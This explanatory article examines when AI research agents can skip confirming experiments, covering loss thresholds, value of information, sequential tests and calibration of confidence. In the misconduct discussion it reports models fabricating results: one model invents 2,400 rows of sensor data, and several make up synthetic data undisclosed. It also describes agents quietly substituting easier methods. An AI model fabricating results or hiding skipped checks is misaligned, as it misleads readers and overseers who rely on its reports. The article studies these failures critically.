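# When an AI scientist should be trusted to skip a verification step

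## What counts as a verification step, and what it means to skip one

A research agent, or AI scientist, is an AI system that plans and carries out research steps itself, such as writing code, running experiments and reporting results. Most of these systems combine a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, with other components. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) list the usual ones as literature search, tools for running code, a critic that comments on drafts, and a memory that lasts from one call to the next. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) count a system as an agent if it chooses its own next action in at least one stage of the research, which excludes a chatbot that a person steers through every step.

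Running an experiment takes far more time and money than having a language model predict the result. An agent therefore repeatedly chooses between running a test and relying on the result it expects, often with no human involved. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) cites an automated system called FARS that completed 100 papers in 228 hours without human intervention, at an average of $1,040 each.

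### One hypothesis, from idea to paper

The best-documented example comes from The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes its four phases: it generates ideas, runs experiments on a computer, writes a paper and reviews it. Its developers entered three of its papers in a workshop at a major machine-learning conference. One scored above the average acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it, as they had agreed in advance.

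That paper began with a hypothesis about a known weakness of neural networks, which often fail on new combinations of familiar parts. According to *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), the agent proposed a training penalty that discourages the network's internal representation from changing much between one input symbol and the next, and predicted that networks trained with it would handle unseen combinations better. It then trained networks on synthetic arithmetic expressions with and without the penalty. The penalty did not significantly improve results and sometimes hindered training, so the agent wrote up a negative result.

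Had the agent stopped at its prediction, it would have held a plausible idea and a wrong conclusion. The experiment overturned the belief.

The same project also lacked a check it needed. When the developers examined the code, they found roughly 57% overlap between the training and test data. A network's score on examples it has already seen is poor evidence of how it handles new ones. Counting the shared examples takes a few lines of code, and the count could have undermined the comparison the whole paper rested on.

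Laboratory agents follow the same sequence with slower experiments. *Robin* (2025) describes a system that looked for treatments for dry macular degeneration, a disease of the retina. The system proposed that drugs called ROCK inhibitors would help retinal cells engulf debris. Over repeated rounds of laboratory tests, one of these drugs, ripasudil, was the most potent of the compounds tried.

### A step that could overturn the claim

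A verification step is an action whose result could show that a claim the agent already believes is wrong. Confirming experiments, controls, re-runs and proof checks usually qualify, but each has to meet this definition. *What is replication?* (Nosek and Errington, 2020) similarly defines a replication as a study in which any outcome would bear on an earlier claim, and rejects the common view that replicating a study means repeating its procedure. Agreement has to raise confidence in the claim, and disagreement has to lower it. Many studies called "conceptual replications" fail the second condition, because researchers attribute a contrary result to the changed setting and keep the theory. Likewise, an agent that would explain away any unwelcome result doesn't verify a claim by running an experiment.

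The experiment's design can also spoil the test. An agent might change the method, the dataset and a training setting together, see the score go up, and credit the method. Ding and colleagues point out that such an agent has only observed a difference. They found that current systems check that an experiment ran and that a number changed, but rarely check whether the comparison was properly controlled.

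Much of what an agent runs is exploration, done before it has a claim to test. The AI Scientist, for example, tries many training settings to see which works best, and skipping some of them narrows the search but leaves no belief untested. Once the agent has concluded that one setting beats another, comparing the two again is a verification step, even if the code is identical. The system has a separate routine for re-running an experiment with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the chance elements of a run.

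Some repeated runs have almost no chance of changing a conclusion. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test of models that interpret images and video, includes three runs of one model with different seeds, and the standard deviation of the scores was below half a point on every task measured. That was predictable because the model always chose its most probable output. The runs also used the same test questions, and the choice of questions is the main source of uncertainty in such scores. Thirty more seeds would hardly affect a claim that one model beats another, but a new sample of questions might.

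An agent rereading its own reasoning and finding it sound is the hardest case to exclude from what counts as verification, because rereading does catch mistakes. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) found that models often notice and repair mistakes in the middle of their reasoning, about 19 times per problem, and that these repairs help them reach the right answer. Checks made after the model has an answer are less useful, because most end by restating it, right or wrong. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models reviewing their own work flagged 55% of their wrong responses, and 59% when they had to answer checking questions without seeing the response. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 models as checkers and found that models gained least from checking themselves and most from being checked by a model from a different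 family. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

Rereading can expose an error in arithmetic or logic, but it adds no new evidence about the world, so it cannot settle how a training run or a cell culture will behave. For empirical claims, rereading is part of forming the belief rather than verifying it. A check by a second model is better, but it has the same limit unless that model runs a test.

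### Four acts that are easy to confuse

Skipping a verification step means relying on a claim without doing a check that was available. If the agent in the example had never trained its networks, it could still have done four different things.

It could have judged the penalty unpromising and moved on to another idea. Researchers do this daily, and some agents now do it by design. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, built one that predicts which candidate solutions will do well before it runs any. Most agents still run every candidate, according to *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026). Dropping a candidate untested doesn't give readers a false claim, but it can mean missing a finding. That loss can be serious. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) notes that valid solutions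 to hard discovery problems are rare, so one wrong rejection may lose an important discovery. The omission matters to readers if the resulting paper then calls the surviving idea the best of those considered.

The agent could have written that it expected the penalty to help and had not tested this. That would be a disclosed skip, meaning one that the agent's report states openly, with the claim marked as predicted and not tested. *Kepler* (2026), an agent for the interactive puzzles of the ARC-AGI-3 reasoning test, does this on a small scale. Before each move it tries to predict what the screen will show, and it abandons its plan if the prediction fails. When it has no prediction to compare, it makes the move anyway and labels it "UNVERIFIED". The label does not make the move any safer, and a mistaken plan can continue through unverified moves, but a later reader can see which moves were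 not checked.

It could have written, without qualification, that the penalty helps, and the reader would have seen the same sentence that a successful experiment would have produced. Yang and colleagues include a similar case in their catalogue of misconduct, the "specification downgrade", in which an agent substitutes an easier method without saying so and claims to have met the original requirements.

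Or it could have printed accuracy figures for a run that never took place. Yang and colleagues got agents to fabricate results like this by giving them a sensor data file that had column headings but no data. One model, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, reported loading 2,400 rows, gave an average bearing temperature of 62.3°C and drew up a maintenance schedule for machines that did not exist.

An undisclosed skip and an invented result both mislead. The unqualified claim that the penalty helps might have turned out to be true, whereas invented figures give a false account of what happened in the laboratory or on the computer, even if a later experiment produces the same numbers. When data were missing, all seven models that Yang and colleagues tested made up synthetic data, and they differed only in whether they disclosed it. Labelling synthetic data openly avoids deceiving readers, but conclusions drawn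 from the data are still not findings about the real machines.

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) distinguish fabricated numbers from misattributed ones, which the agent did compute but the resulting paper attaches to the wrong experiment. They also warn against treating a number as false merely because a checker cannot trace it.

One can draw all of these distinctions by comparing the agent's report with the records of what ran, without knowing what the agent intended. The US rules on research misconduct by people do not require deliberate deceit either. They also cover recklessness, which Bloomberg Law's *HHS Federal Rule Change Clarifies Research Misconduct Proceedings* quotes as acting "with indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification, or plagiarism".

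### One seed instead of five, and a borrowed control

An agent plans to run an experiment under five random seeds but runs it under only one. Whether it has skipped a verification step depends on how much results vary between seeds relative to the difference it wants to claim. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models under 20 seeds each and found that accuracy on a set of 30 competition mathematics problems varied by up to 15%. One extra correct answer on that set shifts the score by about three points. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), changing only the seed across three training runs affected results more than any change of data or recipe that the researchers tried. In settings like these, the four missing runs could easily have reversed the claim, so leaving them out counts as skipping a verification step. With a half-point spread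 like that of VANTAGE-Bench, the four runs would be close to routine repetition, unless the claimed difference was also about half a point.

A single run gives no estimate of the spread, so the agent can know that the other four runs are redundant only if someone has already measured the variation on a comparable set-up.

An AI scientist that runs an experiment with one seed instead of the usual several can disclose the skip by writing "one seed" in the methods section. If it doesn't give the number of seeds, readers will assume it followed the usual practice. If it reports an average over five seeds, it has fabricated the result.

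In the second case, a laboratory agent leaves out a control, the untreated sample that serves as a comparison, because published papers already report how untreated cells behave. This is risky because a published result may depend on a condition that no one has identified. Nosek and Errington give the example of Otto Loewi, who showed that a frog's vagus nerve releases a substance that inhibits the heart. Later attempts to repeat the result failed, including some of Loewi's own. The original frogs were winter frogs and the later ones were summer frogs, whose hearts respond differently to the substance, but no one had yet identified the season as critical.

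An agent that uses a number from the literature instead of running a control alongside the experiment skips a verification step, because the published number can't reveal that today's cells or reagents are behaving oddly. The skip is disclosed if the agent reports where the comparison values came from. Agents have particular reason to be careful here because, as Bisht and colleagues observe, the published record these models learn from leaves out much of what laboratory workers know, such as which reagents vary between suppliers and which protocols need unwritten adjustments. The same kind of skip occurs in machine learning when an agent copies a baseline score from an earlier paper that used different code or split the data differently.

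### From seconds to months

How much an AI scientist saves by skipping a verification step depends heavily on the field. The review *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik and four co-authors, 2026) contrasts biomedicine with mathematics and program search. In mathematics and program search, a computer can check a candidate solution using negligible resources, often immediately. AI systems can therefore propose and score candidates in bulk, which has let them tighten the known bounds on some decades-old open problems. In biomedicine, each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative, so an agent has to learn from sparse, late and noisy feedback.

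Many kinds of check lie between these extremes, and they differ in how long they take and in what a favourable result establishes. The times below for proofs, density functional calculations and synthesis come from Bisht and colleagues; the others are typical orders of magnitude.

| Check | Time | What a favourable result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Seconds | Whether the formal statement captures the informal claim |
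| Unit test of a program | Seconds | Behaviour on inputs outside the test |
| Training run of a model | Hours, or far longer for large models | Whether the result holds for other seeds and data |
| Density functional calculation (a quantum-mechanical estimate of a material's properties) | Hours | Whether the material is really stable, since the result is a proxy |
| Laboratory assay | Days or weeks | Whether the effect appears outside the assay |
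| Attempt to synthesise a material | Up to months | What the product is, which needs interpretation |

An agent with a proof checker has almost no reason to skip using it. Even so, the checker cannot establish whether the formal statement means what the mathematician meant, and a person may need to judge that. In a laboratory, no agent could test everything it believes, so it will skip most of the checks it can think of and has to choose which ones to run. Running a noisy assay once can also be little different from skipping it, because the result may leave the claim nearly as uncertain as before. Any rule for deciding when to skip a test has to weigh the resources the test takes against what its result could change.

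Ding and colleagues rank checks on eight levels, by whether passing guarantees that a claim is true and by how hard it is for a false claim to pass. Formal proof ranks highest, followed by executable tests and physical experiments, and a model's own judgement ranks lowest. An agent that skips a training run or an assay replaces a high-ranking check with its own judgement. A confidence score improves on that judgement alone if someone has compared past scores with outcomes, but it still shows only that similar cases usually turned out right, whereas an executed test checks the current case.

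### Relying on a prediction and permitting the choice

Whether an AI scientist should be "trusted" to skip a step can mean whether the agent should rely on its prediction or whether people should let the agent make that decision. The first question depends on how often such predictions are right and how serious an error would be.

The answers can differ. An agent might be right 99 times in 100, but if nobody outside has the records to establish that, its users have no good grounds for letting it choose when to skip a check. People might also reasonably leave that choice to a mediocre predictor where its errors do little harm and come to light quickly. Alfaqeeh and colleagues write that people can question a human analyst about a report, but an agent's report often goes to readers who never look at the code or the logs. Those readers may accept numbers that only look credible, or reject sound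 work because some of it is hard to check.

Zitnik envisions scientists choosing which experiments to pursue, while the AI keeps reviewing hypotheses against new results and records the hypothesis behind each result. Under that arrangement, even an AI that predicted results extremely well would have no authority to skip an experiment the scientists had chosen.

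## When a confirming experiment is worth its cost

An agent that has predicted a result can rely on the prediction, drop it, or run the confirming experiment before deciding. Which option has the lowest expected cost depends on four quantities. Let *p* be the probability that the prediction is right, *L* the loss from relying on a wrong prediction, *G* the loss from dropping a right one, and *c* the cost of the experiment. *L*, *G*, and *c* must be in the same unit, such as dollars or hours of computer time. For now, assume the experiment always reveals whether the prediction is right.

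### Three zones

Suppose the claim is right with probability *p*. If the agent relies on the claim without testing it, the agent loses *L* when the claim is wrong, so the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*L*. If the agent discards the claim without testing it, the agent loses *G* when the claim is right, so the expected loss is *pG*. Testing costs *c* whatever the result, and the agent then acts correctly. Testing is therefore worthwhile only if *c* is less than both (1 − *p*)*L* and *pG*.

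Solving each condition for *p* gives two limits:

- if *p* is below *c*/*G*, reject the claim untested;
- if *p* is between *c*/*G* and 1 − *c*/*L*, test it;
- if *p* is above 1 − *c*/*L*, accept it untested.

Consider the previous section's claim that a training penalty helps networks handle new combinations. Suppose the training runs take 1 unit of work, a wrong claim would waste 20 units of later work, and dropping a true claim would lose a finding worth 5 units. The experiment is then worth running if the probability that the claim is true is between 1/5 = 0.20 and 1 − 1/20 = 0.95.

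| Probability that the claim is right | Average loss if accepted untested | Average loss if rejected untested | Cost of testing | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 18 | 0.5 | 1 | Reject |
| 0.50 | 10 | 2.5 | 1 | Test |
| 0.90 | 2 | 4.5 | 1 | Test |
| 0.97 | 0.6 | 4.85 | 1 | Accept |

Without a test, the agent would switch from rejecting to accepting at *p* = *L*/(*L* + *G*), which is 0.80 here. At that point either choice loses 4 on average. That is the most a test could save in this example, so a test costing more than 4 isn't worth running at any level of confidence.

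Doctors face the same problem. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* describes how a rapid test replaces the single threshold for treating a feverish child with two. The clinician neither tests nor treats below the lower threshold, and treats without testing above the upper one. The test is useful only between the two.

### When one error costs far more than the other

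If *L* rises to 500 and everything else stays the same, accepting the claim untested requires *p* above 1 − 1/500 = 0.998. At *p* = 0.99, which was high enough before, relying on the claim now loses 5 on average, compared with 1 for the test. The lower limit stays at 0.20 because it depends only on *c* and *G*. The agent also needs a far more precise estimate of *p* than before, and whether its estimates are reliable at all is a separate question.

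High stakes don't justify unlimited testing. The agent can always drop the claim and lose at most *G*, so no test costing more than 5 is worth running here, however large *L* becomes. If a claim would be only mildly useful if right but disastrous if wrong, the best choice may be to drop it.

In medicine, the greater risk can lie in waiting or in treating. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria, which clinicians may treat even when it is not very probable because delay can kill, with a suspicious lung lesion, for which they want near certainty before giving chemotherapy because it is so toxic.

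Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, applied this reasoning to software agents that act on stored facts. Their example is a shipping address saved sixty days ago. An agent can reasonably send routine documents there without checking, but should confirm the address before sending something valuable. In one experiment, they varied the size of the potential loss while keeping the action and the evidence fixed. Their system checked 0% of low-loss cases, 15.8% of medium-loss cases and 62.8% of high-loss cases. It never took a harmful action in a high-loss case, whereas a version that ignored the loss did so 64.2% of the time. However, the system was given the size of each loss, which a research agent usually has to guess.

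### Tests that make mistakes

Most experiments are imperfect. Suppose a test catches wrong claims with probability *d* and condemns right ones with probability *a*, and the agent acts on whatever it finds. The average loss from testing is now *c* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*L* + *paG*: the cost of the test, plus the wrong claims that slip through, plus the right claims that the agent throws away. Comparing this with (1 − *p*)*L*, accepting untested is better when

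(1 − *p*)*dL* < *c* + *paG*.

A confirming experiment is worth running when the loss it would prevent is greater than everything lost by running it, including good claims rejected because of false alarms.

With *d* = 0.8, *a* = 0.1 and the original costs, the agent should accept the claim without testing if its belief in the claim is above about 0.91, compared with 0.95 for a perfect test. The limit below which it should reject the claim without testing moves much further, from 0.20 to about 0.59. A mediocre test is therefore worth running over a much narrower range of beliefs than a perfect one.

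If *L* is 500, the same test is worth running only when the agent's belief in the claim is between about 0.967 and 0.996. Below that range the agent should drop the claim without testing it, because the test passes one wrong claim in five and a pass would not be reassuring enough. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that as the loss from an error grows, the best choice for a fixed belief can move from going ahead, to checking, to declining without a check. With a weak test, higher stakes call for more checking only up to a point. Beyond it, the agent needs a better test or should give up the claim.

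### A result that cannot change the action

The value of information is how much seeing a test result before deciding improves the expected outcome, not counting the cost of the test. Ronald Howard set out the idea in *Information Value Theory* (1966). At *p* = 0.90 in the first example, the best choice without a test loses 2 on average, and a perfect test would reduce that loss to zero. The information is worth 2, so running the test at a cost of 1 makes sense.

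Suppose instead that the agent will publish the claim whatever the experiment shows. It still has a 90% chance of losing nothing and a 10% chance of losing 20, so its expected loss is still 2. The result may make the agent more or less confident, but the experiment has no benefit because it can't change the decision. Wang and colleagues show that, averaged over the possible results, a test leaves the expected loss of any fixed action unchanged. An agent that scored checks by how much they reduce the expected loss of an action it had already chosen would therefore never find one worth running.

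A test can also be worthless to an agent that is willing to change its mind. At *p* = 0.99, with the original costs and the imperfect test, the claim would still be about 93% likely to be right after a failed test. The agent should accept any claim above 80%, so it should accept this one whether the test passes or fails, and the test has no value even if it is free. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* gives the clinical case of a patient so likely to have tuberculosis that a negative result would leave the probability above the treatment threshold. The doctor should start treatment without the test.

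Language models often run such tests. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) gave seven models scenarios in which they could test a collaborator before relying on it. Testing was the best choice in 42 scenarios, and skipping the test was best in 32. In 17 scenarios, neither test could have reduced later costs, even if it had been free. In another, the test was informative but cost more than it was worth, and six of the seven models ran it. The models also skipped tests that were worth running. They made the wrong choice 28.2% of the time at this first stage, much more often than at later stages.

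### Testing until the evidence is strong enough

So far the agent has chosen between one test and none, but it can often run a test, look at the result and decide whether to run another. Coleman describes the wartime problem that led to the theory of this choice in *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*. The US Navy was comparing two projectile designs by firing them in pairs, and the standard method required a fixed number of firings, such as 1,000. A Navy captain objected that an experienced officer would often see the answer after a few hundred. The economists Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis could not solve the problem and took it to the statistician Abraham Wald.

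Wald published the solution in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). After every observation, the experimenter accepts the hypothesis, rejects it, or, if the evidence falls between two cut-offs, makes another observation. A higher cost per observation brings the cut-offs closer together. These are the same three zones, but the agent checks which one it is in after each result, using the new *p*. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that, for deciding between two simple alternatives, no test with equally low error rates needs fewer observations on average.

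An agent that looks only one test ahead can skip tests that are worth running. When *L* = 500, the agent needs a belief of about 0.990 to accept the claim without further tests. If it starts at *p* = 0.93, one pass of the imperfect test raises *p* only to 0.984, so a single test cannot change the action and has no value. A second pass would raise *p* to 0.996. Planning for both tests, and stopping if the first fails, lowers the average loss from 4.65 to about 4.13.

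Wang and colleagues met the same problem in practice. In one configuration, their system allowed only 17% of safe actions when it valued each check alone, but all of them when it could also look two checks ahead. It allowed no harmful actions in either case.

For a research agent, the obvious use is in deciding how many random seeds to run. It can run one or two, and run more only if the answer is still in doubt. The agent has to fix the cut-offs for stopping beforehand, because if it adds runs until the average looks favourable, it will accept many wrong claims. The errors also need to be independent across runs. In the paper from the previous section, the training and test data overlapped, so runs with further seeds would all have had the same fault.

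### Costs that are hard to price

The arithmetic is easy once someone has supplied *L*, *G* and *c*. In research, *L* is usually the hardest.

Average loss is a sensible guide when an agent makes many decisions and its users can absorb the bad ones, but some harm is irreversible. A patient's only tissue sample, for example, can't be replaced. One response is to set a fixed ceiling on the probability of serious harm. The system from Wang and colleagues goes ahead only if the probability is below that ceiling, even when going ahead has the lowest expected cost.

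Other losses grow after the decision. If ten later experiments depend on a wrong claim and each uses 1 unit of resources, *L* is at least 10, and the agent may not know in advance how many such experiments there will be. Some of them may expose the error and limit the loss. A claim is therefore usually worth testing at the start of a long project, even if it would not be worth testing at the end.

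*c* should include delay. Even for a cheap assay, *c* is high if everything else has to wait two weeks for the result. Often the agent can start the assay and carry on as if the claim were right. If the claim is wrong, the agent then loses about two weeks of work, provided that nothing irreversible happens in the meantime and nobody publishes the claim.

The agent's operator pays for the experiment, but most of the loss from a false result may fall on readers who build on it. Suppose the operator bears only a tenth of the original loss of 20 and considers only that share. It would then accept the claim untested at any confidence above 1 − 1/2 = 0.50, although the threshold is 0.95 when everyone's losses are counted. Improving the agent's predictions does not correct this. Marking the claim as untested helps because readers can then check it before they depend on it, which lowers *L*.

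Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations leave out reputational damage, delayed effects and harm to people downstream. They recommend that anyone who sets the losses by hand document them and have them audited, since they determine whose harms count.

### How language-model agents make the choice

A language model can follow the rule if it is given the probabilities. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) gave a small model a puzzle with three boxes, one of which held a prize. Looking inside a box shrank the prize by a known factor, so the best policy was to guess once one box was likely enough to hold it. The model followed this policy in 94% of games with the probabilities in its prompt and in 23% without them, which is unsurprising because the rule requires *p*. On factual questions, where the probabilities had to come from the model's own adjusted confidence,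 they helped much less, raising the average reward from 0.283 to 0.293.

In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined how well models decide when to use a tool. They tested seven models on six tasks with either a web search or a calculator. Each model answered every question under three conditions: without the tool, with the tool required, and with the tool optional. Comparing the first two answers shows whether the model needed help and whether the tool provided it, which can then be compared with the model's choice in the third condition.

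On a task that involved describing people, places and other entities from real chat logs, GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without search and 0.86 when it had to search every time. When it could choose, it searched on 32% of questions and scored 0.85. Taking the better answer to each question would have given 0.94, with searches on 39% of questions. So the model searched about as often as it should have, but on the wrong questions. The gap between 0.85 and 0.94 somewhat overstates the possible improvement, because the higher score comes from picking the better of two answers after marking both, and some of the difference between them is luck. Other models hardly distinguished between questions. Mistral 3.1 never searched and scored 0.70, when searching every time would have given it 0.83, while Llama 3.2 always searched.

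Using the search tool improved 44% of the answers where GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, needed help, but it also worsened 32% of the answers to questions the model already answered well.

Wu and colleagues then trained small classifiers on the models' internal activations. One predicted whether a model needed help, and for most models it was more accurate than asking the model. Using it to decide when to search raised GPT-OSS-120B's score from 0.72 to 0.76, but also raised the share of questions on which the model searched from 30% to 72%. Another classifier, which predicted whether the tool would help, was much less reliable. In the terms used above, need corresponds roughly to 1 − *p*, and helpfulness depends on the quality of the test and on how the agent uses the result. A research agent may therefore have some ability to tell when it is likely to be wrong but still be poor at judging which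 experiment would correct the error.

*Scores Are Not Decisions* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that even an accurate confidence score doesn't determine the right decision by itself. The paper's system receives a ranked list of tools and decides how many to give the agent, starting from the top, before the agent begins work. A task earns 1 point if the agent has every tool it needs, minus a penalty for each tool supplied.

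Suppose that in two tasks the tools chosen so far have a 60% chance of being enough. The next tool has a 30% chance of completing the set in the first task and a 2% chance in the second. If each added tool deducts 0.12 points, adding it is worthwhile only in the first task. The 60% estimate is correct for both tasks, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their system on the difference in payoff between stopping and the best way of continuing, and gave more weight to mistakes that lost more points.

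The evaluation covered 1,343 tasks in five domains. On the main set of 67 retail tasks with equal tool costs, the method averaged 0.400 points. A system that predicted whether the tools were sufficient and stopped above a threshold averaged 0.352, and perfect stopping would have given 0.513. A simple cut-off on the ranking scores reached 0.376, so much of the benefit was available without new theory. The method's advantage over predicting sufficiency generally grew when tools were expensive or differed widely in cost. In live runs, the agent received an average of 4.4 of the seven tools and completed 67% of tasks, compared with 58% when it had all seven, though the difference in completion rates could be due to chance.

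A confidence gate runs the real experiment when the confidence score falls below a set threshold. It has the same flaw if it uses one threshold for every claim. If a perfect test costs 1, an agent should skip the test of a claim at *p* = 0.96 when *L* is 20 and run it when *L* is 500.

Neither study involved scientific experiments. A web search costs cents and a training run can cost thousands of dollars, so how models use searches may not carry over to how they use training runs.

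### Whether confirming tests are the right tests

All of this assumes that the agent has a claim and is deciding whether to test it. In *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science*, Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman argue that choosing experiments based on one's theories is a mistake. They simulated groups of scientists studying an artificial world of clustered points, each with 20 or 100 measurable properties. Each simulated scientist chose the value of one property, observed other properties, and updated a small neural network that served as its theory. Some looked for data close to what their theory already explained well. Others looked for data that their theory explained badly, data on which two scientists' theories disagreed, or data as far as possible from earlier observations. The rest chose at random.

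Across 9,060 simulations, the simulated scientists who chose experiments at random ended with the most accurate theories of the world. Those who sought confirmation ended with the least accurate theories, but these fitted the data they had collected better than almost anyone else's because they had sampled the easy parts of the world. Starting the scientists with a better theory, trained on up to 100 random observations, did not change the ranking of the strategies.

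This is a serious problem for the decision rule, which depends on an estimate of *p*. If an agent mostly tests the kinds of claims it already predicts well, it will build up an excellent record, and the value of *p* estimated from that record will be too high for other claims.

The simulations are a weaker argument against confirming experiments, though. They score a theory on how well it describes a whole domain, while an agent deciding whether to rely on one claim has a narrower question. A randomly chosen experiment will rarely bear on that claim, so its *d* in the formula is close to zero. All observations in the simulations also take the same resources, and all errors are equally bad. Even the "falsification" strategy is only a loose version of falsification, since it just collects more data near points that the theory explains badly. A scientist trying to refute a claim would work out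 what should happen if it were false and look for that.

Dubova and colleagues concede that targeted sampling can speed up learning when the scientist's prior knowledge is accurate, that theory-driven experiments may be quicker or easier to run, and that their scoring gives no credit for specialising. They do not advise individual scientists to always avoid theory-driven experiments.

How an agent looks for a refutation seems to matter. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) compared agents that asked what had to be true for an action to be right with agents that asked how it could be wrong. Asking how it could be wrong improved the checks when the agent wrote down its suspicions before testing them. The resulting system, BlackSwan, also looked in more useful places than an earlier system, ACCORD. In 53.1% of ACCORD's failed tasks, its checks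 never reached the application containing the fault, compared with 11.3% for BlackSwan.

The most common error for every agent in that study was failing to propose a necessary change, and so never checking it. A research agent can likewise test every claim it makes and still miss a confounding factor it never considered. Random choice has an advantage here. An agent can keep its confirming tests and also run some experiments under randomly chosen conditions, including some where it is confident of the answer.

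## Whether agents know which of their predictions are right

The rule for skipping a test assumes that *p*, the probability that a prediction is right, is known. In practice an agent has to estimate *p*, usually by stating a confidence score with each prediction. An agent can be right quite often and still give its wrong predictions nearly the same confidence scores as its right ones.

### Accuracy, calibration and discrimination

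Accuracy is the share of an agent's predictions that are right. Calibration is how closely the agent's stated confidence matches its accuracy at that confidence. When a calibrated agent states 80% confidence, it is right about 80% of the time. Discrimination is how well its confidence scores rank right predictions above wrong ones.

The table below shows four imaginary agents, each predicting the outcomes of 100 experiments. As in the previous section, a test costs 1, relying on a wrong prediction costs 20, and dropping a right one costs 5. The agents therefore accept predictions above 95% confidence, drop those below 20%, and test the rest. An agent can reasonably have only 8% confidence in its best guess when an experiment has many possible outcomes, such as when it predicts a measured value.

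| Agent | Stated confidence | Share that prove right | What the agent does | Total loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% on all 100 | 80% | Tests all | 100 | 0.16 |
| B | 97% on all 100 | 80% | Accepts all | 400 | 0.19 |
| C | 96% on 25, 8% on 75 | 96% and 8% | Accepts 25, drops 75 | 50 | 0.06 |
| D | 70% on 25, 60% on 75 | 96% and 8% | Tests all | 100 | 0.28 |

Agent A is accurate and perfectly calibrated, but it gives every prediction the same score, so it can't identify which ones are safe to rely on. It tests them all, for a loss of 100. Agent C is right only 30% of the time, but its loss is half as large because its score separates 25 predictions that are nearly all right from 75 that are nearly all wrong, and neither group is worth testing.

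Agent D separates the same two groups but gives them the wrong probabilities. Someone who compared its past scores with the outcomes could correct this by reading 70% as 96% and 60% as 8%, and agent D would then do as well as agent C. This kind of correction would not help agent A, because it gives every prediction the same score. Poor calibration is therefore easier to fix than poor discrimination, as long as past outcomes are available and new cases resemble the old ones.

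### What overconfidence costs

Agent B is right 80% of the time, the same as agent A, but always reports 97% confidence. If that confidence were accurate, each skipped test would lose 0.6 on average (3% of 20), less than the 1 spent on running a test, so B skips every test. With its actual error rate of 20%, each skipped test loses 4 on average. Over 100 predictions B loses 400, compared with the 100 it would have spent testing them all.

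Underconfidence usually does less harm than overconfidence. An agent that is right 97% of the time but reports 80% confidence will run a test that costs 1 when skipping it would have lost 0.6 on average, so it wastes 0.4 per prediction. An unnecessary test can't waste more than its own cost, whereas the loss from skipping a necessary one grows with *L*. The exception is when confidence is so low that the agent drops the claim. If it reports 10% confidence in claims that are right 97% of the time, it loses an average of 4.85 per claim by dropping them.

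### Scoring the confidence

The Brier score measures how far stated probabilities are from what happened. It is the average squared difference between each prediction's stated probability and its outcome, which is 1 if the prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong, so lower is better. A prediction made with 97% confidence has a squared difference of 0.0009 if it proves right and 0.94 if it proves wrong. Always saying 50% gives a score of 0.25 whatever happens.

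When an agent uses a limited set of confidence levels, the score breaks down exactly:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the share of predictions at that confidence that prove right. Resolution measures how much that share differs between confidence levels, so it is higher when confidence separates right predictions from wrong ones. Uncertainty depends only on how many predictions are right overall. The Brier score is calibration error minus resolution plus uncertainty, which for agent D is 0.22 − 0.15 + 0.21 = 0.28. Agent D would have had a better score, 0.25, by always saying 50%, even though it ranks its predictions as well as agent C does.

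A Brier score isn't enough to decide whether an agent should skip tests. The scores of agents A and B differ by only 0.03, but B loses four times as much because 80% and 97% fall on opposite sides of the 95% cut-off for skipping a test.

A risk–coverage curve is more relevant to deciding whether to skip a verification step. It plots the error rate among the predictions an agent acts on (the risk) against the share of predictions it acts on (the coverage), starting with the most confident. For agent C, the error rate is 4% at 25% coverage and 70% at full coverage. For agent A, the curve is flat at 20% because the agent can only choose at random which predictions to act on. The curve depends only on how the predictions are ranked, so agents C and D have the same curve.

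The error rate on the curve is an average, so it can be low even when predictions near the cut-off are often wrong. Suppose an agent skips 100 tests and four of its predictions are wrong, all among the 20 it was least confident about. The overall error rate of 4% is within the 5% the rule allows. But the error rate among those 20 predictions was 20%, so each skipped test among them lost 4 on average.

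It also takes many past cases to show that an agent is reliable when it is highly confident. If it has made 60 predictions above the 95% cut-off and all were right, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 5%. For the 99.8% cut-off that applied when *L* was 500, the equivalent record would be about 1,500 predictions without an error.

### Predicting experiments without running them

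*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can predict the results of real experiments and identify which of their predictions are reliable. Specialists wrote 405 tasks based on studies in physics, chemistry and biology, all published after March 2025 so that the models could not have seen the results in training. Each task describes an experiment and what the researchers measured, then asks for the outcome. One asks how two kinds of capuchin monkey compared when researchers gave them food to share and puzzle boxes to open. The white-faced capuchins were less tolerant of each other and worse at the puzzles. About 40% of the tasks were multiple-choice, 32% required an answer in words and 28% required a number within an accepted range.

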